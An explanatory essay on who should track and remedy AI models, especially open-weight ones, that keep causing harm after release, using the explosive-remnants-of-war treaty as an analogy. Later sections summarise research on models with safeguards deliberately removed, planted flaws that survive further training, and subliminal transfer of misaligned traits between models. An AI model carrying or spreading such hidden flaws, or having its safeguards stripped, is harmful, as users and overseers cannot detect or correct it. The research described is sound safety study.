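# Who must track and remediate AI systems that keep causing harm after release

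## Released AI models and the treaty on explosive remnants of war

An AI model can keep causing harm long after the organisation that trained it has stopped supporting it, withdrawn it or lost track of the copies. Somebody then has to find the copies, warn the people who rely on them, repair or delete the copies, and pay for the damage. Who should do this is unsettled, especially for models that anyone can download. There is no consensus even on how to manage the risks of these models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

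Unexploded and abandoned munitions pose a comparable problem after wars. Since 2006, a treaty known as Protocol V has divided the work of dealing with them among the parties to the fighting. Its drafters considered only munitions, and it has no legal force over software. It therefore offers lessons for AI only by analogy, and the analogy may hold for some duties but not others.

### Weights, and where they sit

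A modern AI model is a set of files containing numbers called parameters, or weights. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The developer sets the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Computers compare each of the model's predictions with the word that followed in the text and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights then usually stay the same until somebody trains the model again.

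Anyone who has the files, suitable software and strong enough computers has the whole working model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The model also has no fixed purpose. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and note that people frequently adapt them to particular fields.

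A developer's control over a model depends on where the weights are stored. A hosted model runs only on servers that belong to its developer or to a contractor, and users receive its answers but not its weights. The developer can refuse service to a customer, watch for abuse, or switch everyone to a corrected version at once. A company that builds a product on a hosted model may reveal little to the developer about how its customers use it, but the developer can still change or end access from one place.

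An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", although most of these releases leave out the training data and training software. The weights alone are enough to put a copy outside the developer's control, because each download creates another complete copy on a machine the developer does not own. That copy can run without an internet connection, and it works just as well if the developer deletes the original or goes bankrupt.

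Tse and colleagues write that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Users can remove the safeguards by further training, and one person's altered version can spread to many others. The developer cannot impose a fix either, because a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. A developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. These admissions are notable because Z.AI helped to write the document and counts China's first open-source trillion-parameter model among its own releases.

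Open-weight models can now rival hosted ones, and the framework covers those whose risk-relevant capabilities approach or match those of the best models. Running or retraining the largest of them still takes considerable computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect deliberate misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Ordinary users have legitimate reasons to want open-weight models. A hospital can keep patient records on its own premises, a clinic with a poor connection can work offline, and a local firm can adapt a model to a language that large developers neglect.

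### From the developer to a clinic's chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a company (the developer) trains a general-purpose language model and publishes the weights on a hosting platform, a site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope from which people download models. A medical software firm downloads a copy and trains it further on clinic correspondence in Portuguese, so that it can handle local drug names and the way patients write. This makes the firm a modifier and its new model a derivative. A clinic (the deployer) buys the product and puts it on its website as a chatbot that answers questions about appointments and medicines. A patient who uses the chatbot has probably never heard of the developer, the platform or the software firm.

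Suppose the original model confuses two drugs with similar names, and nobody notices for a year and a half. This is latent harm, because the cause was present at release but the effect appears, or is discovered, only later. If the model were hosted, the developer could fix the fault on its own servers, and that would fix the clinic's chatbot. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish corrected weights and the platform can remove the old files, but the chatbot will keep confusing the two drugs until it is updated. The software firm has to learn of the correction, repeat its own training on the new weights, test the result and send it out, and then the clinic has to install it. Other firms may also have built on the same model. Tse and colleagues warn that where a large share of products are built on a few open models, one flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

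The developer might not be at fault. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the modifier means no harm and uses common, innocent data. If the clinic's chatbot starts to recommend doses that the original model would have refused to give, the cause may be the Portuguese letters the firm trained it on, even if neither the firm nor the developer intended or foresaw this. The roles can also overlap. A large hospital with its own engineers may both modify and deploy a model, and a developer may sell hosted access to the same model that it gives away. So knowing that a chatbot has hurt someone is not enough to determine who is responsible for putting things right.

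### Munitions that kill after a war

Armies have long been in something like the AI developer's position. Shells, grenades, rockets and bombs sometimes fail to explode, and retreating forces leave stocks of ammunition behind. Civilians find and disturb these munitions years later. *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war*, a history of the treaty by Maresca, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a 2003 survey that found the problem in at least 82 countries and 10 territories. One clearance organisation reported removing more than a million items left in Iraq by that year's fighting. By then, Laos and Angola had been clearing theirs for decades.

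Explosive remnants of war still kill and injure people. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most in any year since 2020, but this total includes victims of landmines, which Protocol V leaves to other treaties. The charity Humanity & Inclusion (2026) gives a narrower figure from the yearly *Cluster Munition Monitor*, which recorded 117 casualties in 2025 from the remnants of cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area), compared with 946 from cluster munition attacks. Protocol V covers many other types of munition too, so the number of casualties from remnants under the treaty lies somewhere between 117 and 6,929.

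For most of the twentieth century, each party to a war was legally responsible only for the unexploded and abandoned munitions on its own territory. A poor country therefore had to clear munitions left by foreign armies, sometimes after a war in which it had taken no part. The United Nations Environment Programme drew attention to the problem in 1983, and several General Assembly resolutions followed, but no new rules were adopted. In 1997 states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, but the ban did not cover other munitions. When the ICRC studied Kosovo after the war there, it found that these other munitions had caused more than two-thirds of the civilian casualties from unexploded ordnance.

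The campaign for a treaty on explosive remnants of war began in early 2000, when the ICRC and a British organisation, Landmine Action, agreed at an informal meeting that the problem needed a broad approach. Later that year the ICRC put a proposal to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. A state can accept some protocols and decline others. According to Maresca, the proposal's central principle was that those who use munitions that remain after the fighting are responsible for clearing them, or for supplying the technical and material help needed to clear them. The ICRC also wanted users to give technical information to clearance organisations immediately after hostilities and to warn civilians. Finally, it asked for a ban on using cluster bombs and similar weapons against military targets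 in populated areas.

The first three ideas survived in some form, but the ban did not. Russia and the United States were among the governments that thought existing law on targeting was sufficient. A Swiss proposal to make small bombs destroy themselves if they did not explode also failed, after China, Russia and Pakistan objected to the cost of the devices and of altering weapons already in stock. States were more willing to accept duties to clear up munitions than duties on how to design them, and the treaty included measures to make munitions more reliable only as voluntary good practice.

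The form of the agreement stayed in doubt until the last session. The United States preferred a political declaration, which it thought states could conclude faster. Nearly all the others wanted binding law, and the United States agreed after changes to several key provisions. The states parties adopted Protocol V on 28 November 2003. It needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, and a year later it had three, from Sweden, Lithuania and Sierra Leone. Switzerland and Liechtenstein brought the number to twenty on 12 May 2006, according to a United Nations (2007) meeting record. The protocol entered into force six months later, on 12 November.

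Membership of Protocol V has grown steadily but is not universal. By September 2025, 99 of the Convention's 128 parties had accepted it, according to the UN disarmament office's *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (UNODA, 2025). The UN's treaty register, *Protocole relatif aux restes explosifs de guerre*, also lists 99 parties, including China, Russia, Ukraine, the United States and, since 2024, the United Kingdom. Israel, Japan and Türkiye belong to the Convention but are not on the register. Myanmar and Syria, among the places with the greatest need, are outside the Convention altogether, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise in casualties in 2025 chiefly to those two countries.

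The treaty covers "explosive remnants of war", which include unexploded and abandoned ordnance. Unexploded ordnance is munitions that a party to the war used and that should have exploded but did not. Abandoned ordnance is munitions that a party left behind or dumped without using, and no longer controls. The duties fall on the party that fired or abandoned the munitions (the using party) and the party that holds the land where they lie (the party in control). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023) reproduces the full text, which sets out three main duties.

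- **To record:** parties to a war must, as far as practicable, keep information on the munitions they use or abandon and pass it on after the fighting to the party in control or to organisations that clear the land.
- **To mark:** the party in control must mark the areas where remnants lie.
- **To clear:** the party in control must clear, remove or destroy the remnants as soon as feasible, and a using party that does not hold the land must help where feasible.

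These duties fall on the army that fired the shell and on whoever controls the land where it landed, and in most wars people can at least identify both. The factory that made the shell has none of these duties. It is harder to decide who should answer for a released model. The developer made it and chose to release it, the platform distributes copies, the software firm modified one of them, and the clinic runs that copy on its website. All four may have meant no harm, and the developer, who knows most about how the model was made, may be the least able to reach the copy that is causing harm.

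## What the treaty requires and how far states have complied

Almost every duty in Protocol V, including those to record, mark and clear, comes with wording that allows a party to do less or to do it later, and the most detailed instructions are voluntary. Many states have also been slow to prepare for their binding duties. Both facts matter for the comparison with released AI models, because companies would probably ask for the same exceptions that governments obtained.

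### Surveying and clearing the land

The party in control of a territory must do most of the physical work there. Article 3(3) requires it, after active hostilities have ended and "as soon as feasible", to survey the land and assess the threat; decide which places most need marking and clearance, and what is practicable there; mark the remnants and clear, remove or destroy them; and take steps to find the money and people for this work. Article 3(2) repeats the duty to mark and clear, and gives priority to places where remnants pose a serious humanitarian risk. A clearance team should deal with the path villagers use to fetch water before an empty hillside, even if the hillside would be quicker.

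Protocol V's phrase "as soon as feasible" sets no date. A government with no trained teams, no money or no safe way into an area can postpone the work for years and still comply, though the duty never lapses. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a separate 2008 treaty, gives each party ten years to clear its land, with extensions on request. Its deadlines have not made states finish on time. MAG (2026), a clearance charity, cites an assessment that no party was on track to meet its clearance obligations by that treaty's review conference in September 2026. But the deadlines let outsiders see which states are late, which they cannot do under Protocol V.

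The wording is even looser for a party that used explosive ordnance on land it does not control. That party must provide assistance only "where feasible", and Article 3 sets no minimum amount.

### Keeping records and handing them over

Clearance teams work faster if they know what was fired and where it fell. Article 4 therefore requires parties to a war to record this information "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". Once active hostilities end, a party whose munitions may have become remnants must share its records "without delay", as far as practicable and subject to its "legitimate security interests". It must give them to the party that controls the affected area, directly or through a third party such as the United Nations. Organisations that clear land or teach people about the danger can also receive the records on request, once the party holding them is satisfied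 that they do this work.

Part 1 of the Technical Annex lists what a state should try to record. For munitions it has fired, the list is:

- the location of the areas it targeted;
- the approximate number of munitions it used there;
- their type and nature;
- the general location of known and probable unexploded munitions.

A state should record where it has abandoned munitions, and the types and approximate amount at each site. When it releases information, it should also explain how to recognise each munition by its colour, size, shape and markings, and how to dispose of it safely. The annex is voluntary, so a state does not breach the treaty merely by ignoring the list.

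The ICRC's *Identifying and Addressing Challenges to Implementation of Article 4 of Protocol V* (2013) describes in detail how these rules work in practice. It summarises a meeting in Geneva in November 2012, where military officers, lawyers and clearance specialists spoke in a personal capacity. David McIvor, who ran the UN's clearance operations in Libya, said his teams needed exact coordinates, the direction of the attack (munitions do not always land where they are aimed), the kind of target, the type and quantity of munitions, and how the fuses worked. The season and the terrain also mattered, because moving sand in Libya could affect the remnants and the markers.

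"As far as practicable" is a reasonable excuse for leaving exact grenade coordinates out of such records, but a much weaker one for omitting large bombs. Modern artillery often records its fire by computer, and aircraft crews report their strikes. An infantry patrol that fires grenades while moving may be able to report only the rough number and direction. Colonel Jim Burke of the Irish Defence Forces thought that even after a major engagement, an army should be able to record at least the general area, the number of rounds, the type of fuse and the method of making them safe.

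"Legitimate security interests" is a bigger exception, because the party that holds the information also judges whether releasing it would be harmful. The experts disagreed most about fuses. In a crowded city such as Tripoli, a clearance team may not be able to blow up a bomb where it lies, so it needs to know whether the bomb can be disarmed and moved, and whether the fuse has a time delay. Some governments do not want to reveal how their fuses work, and the United States treated the procedures for disarming its munitions as work for governments. A state can help without revealing this information by sending its own specialists, but it must be willing to send them and they must have access.

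### Warning people before the land is safe

Clearance can take decades, and people have to live near the remnants in the meantime. Article 5 requires a party to take "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians in the affected territory it controls. These may include warnings, risk education, marking, fencing and monitoring. The requirement applies even before hostilities end, unlike the duties to clear land and hand over records.

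Part 2 of the Technical Annex describes good practice for warnings and risk education. A warning gives people prompt cautionary information, while risk education is a longer programme in which communities, authorities and aid organisations exchange information about the danger. Signs should be visible, legible and durable, use symbols that local people recognise, and show clearly which side of the boundary is dangerous. Somebody also has to maintain them. These measures matter especially for children, who make up a large proportion of the victims every year, according to the ICRC's *Statement for delivery under the General Debate* (2023).

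Article 5 defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander could decline to fence a field because the fence would show the enemy where troops were about to move, but that reason would be hard to defend once the fighting had moved elsewhere. Poverty can also limit what is practicable, but a spoken warning costs far less than clearance, so a government that cannot afford to clear a field will seldom have a good excuse for not warning people about it.

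### Older munitions and the lack of sanctions

The duties described so far do not cover most of the munitions that earlier wars left behind. Article 1(4) excludes "existing" remnants from Articles 3, 4 and 5, and from Article 8 on cooperation. A remnant is "existing" if it was already there when the Protocol entered into force for the state on whose territory it lies, so the cut-off differs by country. Laos notified its consent on 2 February 2012, according to the list of parties in the UN's *Final document* (2025), and the Protocol took effect there six months later. American bombing of Laos had ended nearly forty years earlier, in 1973, so the unexploded bombs it left are "existing" remnants and those articles do not apply to them.

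Article 7 sets a weaker obligation for these older remnants. An affected party has the right to seek and receive assistance, and every party "in a position to do so" must provide it, "as necessary and feasible". No particular state has to pay, not even the one that dropped the bombs. The United States has paid for a good deal of clearance in Laos, but it chose the amount. The countries that fought the largest wars of the twentieth century probably would not have joined without this cut-off, but it left people living with the older remnants dependent on other governments' goodwill.

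Land is sometimes cleared out of goodwill. UNODA's account of the September 2025 experts' meeting describes an Australian project to resurface the airport in Nauru, a Pacific island that is not a party to the Protocol. Workers found three live munitions, two of them 500-pound bombs, and specialists removed them safely. The project also left Nauru with a national procedure for dealing with such finds.

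If a party breaches the Protocol, the other parties can do little beyond talking to it. Article 11 requires each party to have its armed forces issue suitable instructions and train their personnel. It also commits parties to consult one another and cooperate when problems arise over the treaty's interpretation or application, but it creates no inspectorate, fine or court. The Convention's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, goes somewhat further by requiring parties to impose penal sanctions on people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules.

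### How states understood the duty to keep records

Five years after the Protocol entered into force, its parties asked for an assessment of governments' reports. Few states were reporting fully on Article 4, and the coordinator who made the assessment found "a low level of implementation". The ICRC called the 2012 meeting to find out why. One expert who had taken part in the Protocol's negotiations was surprised, because the negotiators had expected this article to speed up clearance more than any other.

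Part of the trouble was that governments had misread the article. Hine-Wai Loose, an official in the Convention's support unit, said that some states had declared it irrelevant because their territory contained no remnants. They had apparently confused it with Article 3. A country with no remnants on its land still needs to keep records if its army fires shells abroad. Other states described only how they recorded ammunition in training exercises, which left it unclear what they would do in a war.

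Many governments also appeared to misunderstand the timing, thinking they didn't have to do anything until a war began or ended. One expert at the meeting defended this reading, arguing that the duty to collect information arises only in a conflict. Most of the others disagreed, and they had the better argument, because Article 11 requires instructions and training, which an army cannot improvise during the fighting. If gunners have no form to fill in and no office to send it to, the information will be missing or unusable when clearance teams ask for it.

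Ireland followed the majority's reading. After it joined the Protocol, its armed forces set up a working group, consulted every branch that used explosives, tested a recording system with one brigade, and introduced a revised version across the whole force in 2011. An electronic form records the target, fuse, type of shell and number of rounds, and commanders forward the data to a central operations centre. Burke admitted that soldiers had resisted the extra work, but pointed out that the records help an army investigate its own mistakes, such as hitting the wrong target. The treaty clearly changed what Ireland's army does, but that army is small and fires few munitions, so its success does not prove that a large army at war could do as well.

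For larger armies, the treaty's influence is harder to separate from self-interest. A British officer told the meeting that when a British Storm Shadow cruise missile failed to reach its target during the 2011 campaign in Libya, Britain immediately told the clearance agencies, and its military accompanied the team on the ground. Britain joined Protocol V thirteen years later. An American officer described a database from the Iraq war that listed more than 5,000 hazardous areas by the end of the ground campaign, well before the United States joined in 2009. Armies have their own reasons to share such data, since insurgents can take explosives from abandoned shells. Both accounts come from the armed forces themselves, but a clearance specialist at the meeting confirmed that cooperation in Iraq had been close.

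Both examples also come from the winning side. A rule that depends on the user's records works badly when the user no longer exists. In Libya, for instance, members of Muammar Gaddafi's defeated army might have been dead or in hiding, and the new government might have had few records to give.

To make the task easier, the parties had asked the UN's mine action service to design a common electronic template. Several of the experts doubted that one template could serve every party, and a government expert said it did not fit national data systems. One clearance specialist preferred to get the data in its original form because converting it took time, but others wanted a common format because different labels and spellings could change the meaning of a record.

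### Annual reports and stalled conferences

Every party is supposed to report each year on how it applies the Protocol. For 2024, UNODA counted reports from 59 of the 99 parties, about the same as the yearly average of 60 per cent. Since joining, 17 parties had reported every year, six had reported only once, and 24 had never reported.

Filing a report is also weak evidence of performance. The reports describe a state's procedures, and the negotiators never meant them to include data on the munitions it had fired. A state could therefore file excellent reports every year without telling clearance teams where any of its munitions landed. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions each have a body funded to review national reports. Protocol V had no such body, as one expert complained at the ICRC's meeting.

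The parties' annual conference is the obvious place to press a state that reports badly or not at all. According to the UN, when the parties met on 10 November 2025 they could not agree on an agenda or confirm their rules of procedure. They did not consider the report of the September experts' meeting, so that report has no official status. They did adopt a final document and choose topics for 2026, including Article 4 and national reporting.

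The 2026 conference went no better. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that it ended on 12 November without an agreed agenda. Russia would accept the agenda only if observers, including the European Union, spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and in what it called a non-politicised manner. It also wanted the slot to stop if any state party objected to what an observer said. The dispute had little to do with munitions. The European Union had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia had raised similar objections at the parent Convention's annual meeting two years earlier.

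Under Article 10 of the Protocol, a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, can agree to hold a conference. In practice, one state's objection can stop the conference from doing its work, because the Convention's meetings work by consensus.

The dispute carried over into the Convention's Review Conference, a larger meeting held about every five years. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that the states still adopted a final declaration that week. Autonomous weapons received most of the attention. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" in the early hours of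 21 November and left open the legal status of any future instrument.

Parties still have to keep records and clear land despite the failed conferences, and most still file reports. But they have lost, at least for two years running, the one regular meeting at which they could formally question each other about the results.

### Lebanon's missing strike data

In Lebanon, clearance teams had to start without records. In the last days of the 2006 war with Hezbollah, before the ceasefire on 14 August, Israel fired cluster munitions over much of southern Lebanon, and several hundred thousand of the small bombs inside them failed to explode. The United Nations asked Israel that year for data on where it had fired, and Israel handed the data over in May 2009.

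Israel did not breach Protocol V, because it has never joined and the Protocol was not yet in force when the war ended. Lebanon has not joined either. Without the data, clearance teams located the strikes by surveying the ground and talking to residents. They destroyed well over 100,000 of the small bombs before the handover. During the same period, unexploded munitions killed or injured more than 200 civilians and clearance workers.

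Nobody can say how many of these people the data would have saved. Many of the casualties came in the first weeks, as families went back to their homes and fields, so even a two-month delay would have been too long for them. Clearance experts at a 2012 meeting said that people return as soon as the fighting stops in an area, and that incomplete information at that moment is more useful than perfect information later. According to the ICRC's summary, some experts at the meeting nevertheless cited Israel's handover as a sign that states outside the Protocol were beginning to share information. Israel did share the data, but much too late to meet the Protocol's standard of "without delay".

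### Laos and Ukraine

Clearance has increased in recent years, partly because of Protocol V. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Power of humanity* (2022) reports "notable progress" in carrying out the Protocol and the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, including in clearance and risk education. Norwegian People's Aid's *Global clearance of cluster munition remnants reaches record high* (2025) reports that 227.9 square kilometres of land were cleared of cluster munition remnants in 2024, almost 18 per cent more than in 2023. It is impossible to tell how much Protocol V contributed, because many of the countries concerned also have obligations under the cluster munitions treaty, and foreign donors pay for much of the work.

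Laos has far too many unexploded munitions to clear in a few years, even with good progress. American aircraft dropped more than 270 million small bombs there between 1964 and 1973, and by the usual estimate about 80 million did not explode. Unexploded munitions and mines have killed or injured more than 50,000 people in Laos since 1964, including during the war. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) lists Laos among nine countries with new casualties from cluster munitions in 2025. MAG names nine countries that could finish clearing cluster munition remnants by 2031 if they had enough money, and Laos is not one of them.

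Laos has built much of what Article 3 calls for, although the article does not apply to the old bombs there. At the meeting UNODA reported on, the Lao representative described a multi-year plan, trials of drones and AI to find munitions, and a national authority that coordinates survey, clearance and risk education.

In Ukraine, by contrast, all the main duties apply to the munitions that Ukrainian and Russian forces have fired since 2014, because Ukraine joined Protocol V in 2005 and Russia in 2008. At its peak, the area that Ukraine's government considered potentially dangerous was about 174,000 square kilometres, more than a quarter of the country. This includes land suspected of containing mines, which Protocol V does not cover. By 2025 Ukraine had reduced the total to less than 140,000 square kilometres, largely by surveying land and finding it safe to use. Fighting can still delay the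 work. In October 2026 the national authority restricted humanitarian clearance in six regions because of security risks, according to a news item listed with Counter-IED Report's *Cambodia*.

Russia and Ukraine do not have to hand over their records or complete their clearance under the Protocol until active hostilities end. They must already protect civilians in the territory they control and keep records as far as practicable. Each filed a national report for 2024, but these reports need not contain strike data, and no inspector can check the underlying records. Clearance teams will not know whether the records are useful until the two governments hand them over.

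## What counts as a remnant when the thing left behind is software

Protocol V requires states to record, mark and clear only objects that fit the definitions in its Article 2. A similar scheme for AI would need its own definition. A narrow definition would miss many harmful models, and a broad one could require a hospital to delete its copy of a model even if that copy works well.

### Failure and loss of control

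Article 2, in the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, first defines "explosive ordnance" as conventional munitions that contain explosives, except for the mines, booby traps and similar devices that the Convention's amended protocol on mines covers.

Ordnance counts as unexploded if somebody "primed, fused, armed, or otherwise prepared" it for use, a party used it in an armed conflict, and it "should have exploded but failed to do so". Abandoned ordnance is explosive ordnance that a party left or dumped unused and no longer has "under control". It need not be armed or faulty, so a crate of working grenades in a deserted barracks counts as a remnant. A bomb that flattened a house is not a remnant, because it exploded as intended.

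Some AI models meet the condition of failure. Like a shell that fails to explode, a flawed model did not work as intended and remains dangerous, although the shell threatens harm its user intended and the model causes harm its developer did not. A medical model that confuses two drugs meets the condition, but a model that writes persuasive fraudulent emails on request does not if it does so simply because it writes well.

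Loss of control is a poor test of whether an open-weight model is a remnant. The developer loses control of each copy as soon as someone downloads it, so every downloaded copy would qualify. But the developer published the weights for other people to use, and each copy has a new holder who can update or delete it. A chatbot that still answers questions from a server its owner has forgotten is more like abandoned ordnance.

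### Four kinds of continuing harm

Harm can continue after release in at least four ways:

- someone finds a flaw after release;
- people misuse a model that works as designed;
- an organisation leaves a system running without support;
- the effects of a system outlast its withdrawal.

A flaw found after release is the clearest case of latent harm, since the cause was there from the start. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged, for example because opening the file could run hidden code. They found more than 5,000 public code repositories that referred to these models, and 419 derivatives made by further training. One small model for judging the sentiment of a text had over 655,000 downloads and 24 derivatives, some of which had the same unsafe file format. A reference in code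 does not prove that anyone has run the model or come to harm. But the warnings were public, and the researchers found no sign, in the recurring code patterns they studied, that programmers had checked where a model came from.

Misuse is usually not latent harm, because its main cause is a decision that somebody makes after release. The exception is a dangerous ability that the model had at release but nobody knew about, such as the ability to help with a kind of attack that its developer never tested for.

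An unsupported system can become harmful even if it had no flaw at release. Suppose the clinic's chatbot correctly tells patients they can take two medicines together, and a year later a regulator warns against the combination. The chatbot will keep giving the old advice until somebody updates it. This is not latent harm, although the developer could have foreseen that fixed weights would go out of date. The chatbot may also have latent flaws that the developer has already corrected in newer versions.

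### What remains after a system is switched off

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, is concerned with effects that outlast a withdrawn system. He uses "AI debris" for the institutional, social and technical remnants that continue to influence an organisation's decisions, legitimacy and abilities after it stops using a system. He distinguishes six types:

- legitimacy debris, when the public still distrusts the organisation;
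- accountability debris, when nobody is responsible for putting the damage right;
- capability debris, when staff can no longer do the task competently without the system;
- data debris, when records still contain the system's classifications;
- procedural debris, when the workflow still assumes that the system's outputs exist;
- equity debris, when particular people still suffer from its past decisions.

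One of Frimpong's examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It learned from ten years of hiring decisions, most of which had favoured men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon dropped the project because it could not reliably correct the bias. Recruiters who had seen the tool's scores might have kept some of its bias, but Frimpong acknowledges that this is an inference. Nobody audited the tool independently, and Amazon published no review of what happened afterwards.

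The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many fell into debt, and in 2021, after the system was no longer in use, the government reported that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. The algorithm contributed to the harm, but the officials who demanded the money back are also to blame. Families suffered most of this harm while the system was running, so it was not latent. Harm would be latent if a false fraud label stayed in a file and led a lender to refuse someone a loan years later.

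Frimpong proposes a thirteen-step protocol, numbered 0 to 12, for withdrawing a system. The organisation defines what triggers withdrawal, preserves the system's outputs and logs, documents what the system was for, and reviews incidents and near misses. It then checks for damage to its data, workflows, staff skills and public trust, and for unfair effects on particular groups. Finally, it gives people a way to seek redress, names an officer responsible for the remaining risks, makes corrections, informs the public and records the lessons.

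Under the protocol, an organisation would collect evidence against itself. Frimpong recognises this difficulty, and expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers demand it and the law gives some protection to those who disclose failures in good faith. The protocol also suits deployers better than developers of open-weight models, who do not have the logs from other people's copies. A family's debt or a clerk's lost skill is more like an injury from a bomb than the bomb itself, and Protocol V deals with injuries separately, in a provision on help for victims.

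### The number of harmful variants

The best counts concern misuse. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for downloadable models adapted to produce realistic images of identifiable people. On the platform Civitai they found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. They also labelled a separate set of models by hand and found more than 2,000 deepfake variants, 96 per cent of which depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not famous. Download counts do not measure how many images people made, and the researchers could not count models that circulated privately.

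The newest count for language models, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. They were published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had repackaged these models into 8,164 smaller copies that run more easily on ordinary computers, and three accounts had made 52 per cent of them. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 models without safeguards and reported that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 per cent of them. The studies used different methods, so their totals cannot be compared to show a trend. 10a Labs also used an AI model to classify its results and did not have people check a sample.

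Almost none of these variants would count as remnants if AI rules copied Article 2 word for word, because they work as their makers intended and their makers published them on purpose. A definition that depends on malfunction would leave out the best-measured harm.

### How derivatives inherit flaws

A derivative made by further training starts with its parent's weights and therefore its flaws. Further training often leaves much of the original model intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that it typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that flaws planted in a model survived extensive further training on clean data. Flaws can also pass through several generations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of model downloads on Hugging Face are of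 models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

A model can inherit traits from another model's outputs. Developers often train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", a process called distillation. In *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which the student picks up traits with no apparent connection to its training data. In a typical experiment, researchers tell the teacher to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the numbers, train the student on them, and ask for its favourite animal. The student may then answer "owl" far more often than it did before this training.

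Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. A student named Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers when trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, and in about 78 per cent when the teacher had been told to favour him. Inspecting the numbers would probably not have exposed the preference, since a simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. However, one of the three models showed almost no effect, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal.

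Removing suspicious text from the training data may not help either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by about 18 when it contradicted the preference.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the student's background instructions differed between training and testing. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the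 effect after training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

Tang and colleagues also found the effect between unrelated models, though it was much weaker. They compared students with control models that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student began as the same small model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any of the controls, and the median gain among those students was about 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, only 14 per cent of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

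Most of these experiments involved harmless preferences, so they do not show that a confusion between two drugs would spread the same way, though Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour as well as a liking for animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the original flaw could miss the one the student inherited.

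A definition of AI remnants should include derivatives, but not all of them. It would be reasonable to presume that a model built from flawed weights has the flaw until somebody tests it. Presuming the same of every model trained on a flawed model's outputs would be excessive, because the evidence that flaws are inherited this way is weaker. Nobody may know which models those are, either, though technical tests can sometimes identify a model's ancestry.

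### Where weights differ from munitions

A bomb explodes only once, but a model's weights can harm one person after another. Each bomb a team clears also leaves one fewer, whereas anyone can easily copy weights, so the number of flawed copies can grow even while people are deleting them.

Most holders also have good reason to keep their copies, unlike a farmer with an unexploded shell in a field. A translation firm, for example, may depend on a model whose only known flaw is that it confuses two drugs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model let outside researchers study the safety of a system close to the best available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, mention that open-weight models benefit startups, teachers and governments. For an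 ordinary flaw, a warning or a repair will often be better than destroying every copy.
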